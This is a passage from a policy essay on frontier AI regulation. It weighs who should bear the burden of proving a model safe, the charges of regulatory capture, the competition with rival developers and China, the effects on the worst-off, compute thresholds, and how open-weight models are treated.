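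Amodei had suggested similar checkpoints in September. According to NDTV Profit, a model that reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Under that version, the company with the inconclusive tests would have to wait. The November essay is only an outline, though, and Congress could place the burden on either side. The developer would carry it if the law let the agency block a model "unless the developer shows adequate safeguards", and the agency would carry it if the law let it block a model "if the agency finds the safeguards inadequate".

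The limit on self-improvement, by contrast, would bar a new frontier model from helping to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days. A fixed delay gives people time to study the model but does not require them to learn anything, and the model becomes available for research afterward even if doubts remain. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the period, so who would have to justify the extension matters as much as its length. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exception for safety work.

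OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day. According to Parekh, they want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. This resembles a burden of persuasion, but developers would decide whether they had met it, because the essay names no government role and no means of enforcement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

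*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping rules, or the officials who apply them, to serve themselves. In a version of this argument quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of a video start-up, complains that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would let incumbents shut out everyone else. He adds that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

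Fudan University researchers likewise argue that Amodei's warnings help to build confidence in Anthropic and strengthen its position in the industry. This is plausible, but a rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research, so it would not burden a small start-up directly. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the rules, which a company trying to protect itself would be unlikely to request. The concern about officials is more serious, because an agency that could stop any training run would have great power over the industry. Both of Anthropic's limits on that power make it harder to put the burden on developers.

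Charlie Bullock, of the think tank LawAI, accused Anthropic of the opposite fault. He liked the essay but told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill it had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Under that test, a developer would almost never carry the burden of persuasion, because someone else would first have to show that catastrophe was imminent.

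Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that judging models one by one can work. In the essay that Common Dreams quotes, they say nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, and they fear that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right about the science, an honest regulator who put the burden of proof on developers would approve no model with dangerous abilities. So they must expect regulators to lower the standard, as officials did with the Nimrod's safety case, instead of refusing approval.

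The Trump administration rejects most of these proposals. Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, and has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. The strongest case for this position combines the presumption of liberty with the competition argument: regulators cannot foresee how people will use AI, and a mistaken restriction could deprive the country of both the benefits and its lead.

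The Miami Herald reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the next day. An executive order that month had also given intelligence agencies a role in testing new models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Companies therefore could not release whatever they liked despite the administration's opposition to regulation, and they had no published standard to try to meet.

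Congress may try to establish a federal burden of proof after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. It forecasts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, short of the 67 and 290 votes needed to override a veto. A strong burden of proof therefore probably requires either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

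### If careful developers wait and others do not

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitments, Amodei's objection to a general pause and Trump's case against strict rules all rely on an argument about competition. Strict rules may hold back the developers who follow them and leave the most powerful systems to those who don't.

Suppose a careful company's system has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 6 percent chance. If only the first system to arrive matters, and the careful company would otherwise be first, a rule that stops only that company raises the risk from 2 to 6 percent. But if both systems will arrive anyway and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 7.9 percent when both companies go ahead and 6 percent when the careful one waits. The objection therefore depends on the careful company stopping its rival or making it safer.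 Amodei claims that it does, because other companies copy good practices to attract staff.

Now suppose a rule requires both companies to hold back each system until its risk is down to 1 percent. The total risk falls to about 2 percent. The competition argument is therefore a good objection to a burden that one company takes on alone, but a poor one to a burden that every serious competitor has to carry.

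American law cannot bind Chinese developers. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Holding two new models a year for 90 days each would use up about six months of that lead annually if each wait delayed American progress by its full length. The actual loss should be smaller because older models could continue the research. Amodei would also protect the lead by tightening controls on chips and preventing the theft of models. Whether the remaining lead gives developers enough time to meet a demanding standard is an empirical question, and the answer could change quickly.

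Some of the disagreement would remain even if China agreed to the same rules. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. Amodei's other reasons against a pause are AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely. A developer who bore the burden of proof would have to support that belief with evidence.

### What the rules require about the worst-off

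None of the laws in the table requires proof that a model benefits the worst-off people, or even that it leaves no group worse off. Bot Mutiny quotes New York's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California uses the same figures. A model that contributed to 100 separate incidents with 40 deaths each would fall outside this definition, even if all 4,000 victims came from the same poor community. A disaster would also reach the $1 billion threshold much sooner in a rich district than in a poor one.

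The European Code adds harmful manipulation to its list of risks and requires developers who sign it to report serious harm to fundamental rights, but they do not have to show results for each group. Another part of the AI Act comes closer by requiring some organizations, including public authorities, to describe which groups a high-risk system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. This is only a duty to document, and it falls on the organization using the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. *Affirmative safety* would limit the risk of widespread discrimination, but a developer could meet the limit while one small group did badly.

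The focus on catastrophe can be defended because if an AI system might kill everyone, preventing that also protects the worst-off, and a separate test for each group adds little. Separate tests add more when the harm is uneven, as with lost jobs. Amodei expects that AI could bring both very fast growth and very high inequality, and proposes wage insurance and long-term income support for people who lose work. Because these losses are financial, such support may be a better remedy than blocking a model. But developers don't have to show that the support exists before releasing a system that replaces workers.

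The worst-off also stand to benefit from advanced AI. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People in his father's position today could die because of a delay, and the laws do not require anyone to weigh their claims against those of people who can wait.

### Small developers and open-weight models

The American laws use revenue to decide who carries the heavier duties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that every developer above the training threshold must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, while only those with more than $500 million in revenue need a public safety framework. The resource argument supports making rich companies do more of the work, but the revenue test goes too far if it means people must accept greater danger from a poor company's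 model.

In practice, the training threshold already excludes most small developers. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. The European threshold of 10²⁵ works out to about $14 million, which more companies can afford. But if better methods cut the required computing by two thirds a year, a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need about a ninth as many after two years. It would then cost about $15 million and fall outside the American laws. For this reason, Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

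A fairer way to help a small developer is to pay for its tests. A public laboratory could check whether a start-up's model helps with biological weapons, using the same tests and limit as for a large company's.

Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify them. Independent researchers can then examine a model without permission, which reduces the developer's usual information advantage and is a reason to expect less paperwork from the developer. But publication also makes a mistake much harder to correct, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A company that runs a model on its own computers can argue that it will detect misuse and shut off access, but an open-weight developer has to show that the model would be safe enough even after someone had tried to remove its protections.

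The same standard of safety is harder to meet for an open-weight model with dangerous abilities, whether its developer is a large company like Meta or a group of volunteers. The difference is small for a weaker model, because there is little for safeguards to prevent. A developer unsure which kind of model it has can release it in stages, starting with access through its own servers, and publish the weights only after outside testers have tried and failed to make the model dangerous.
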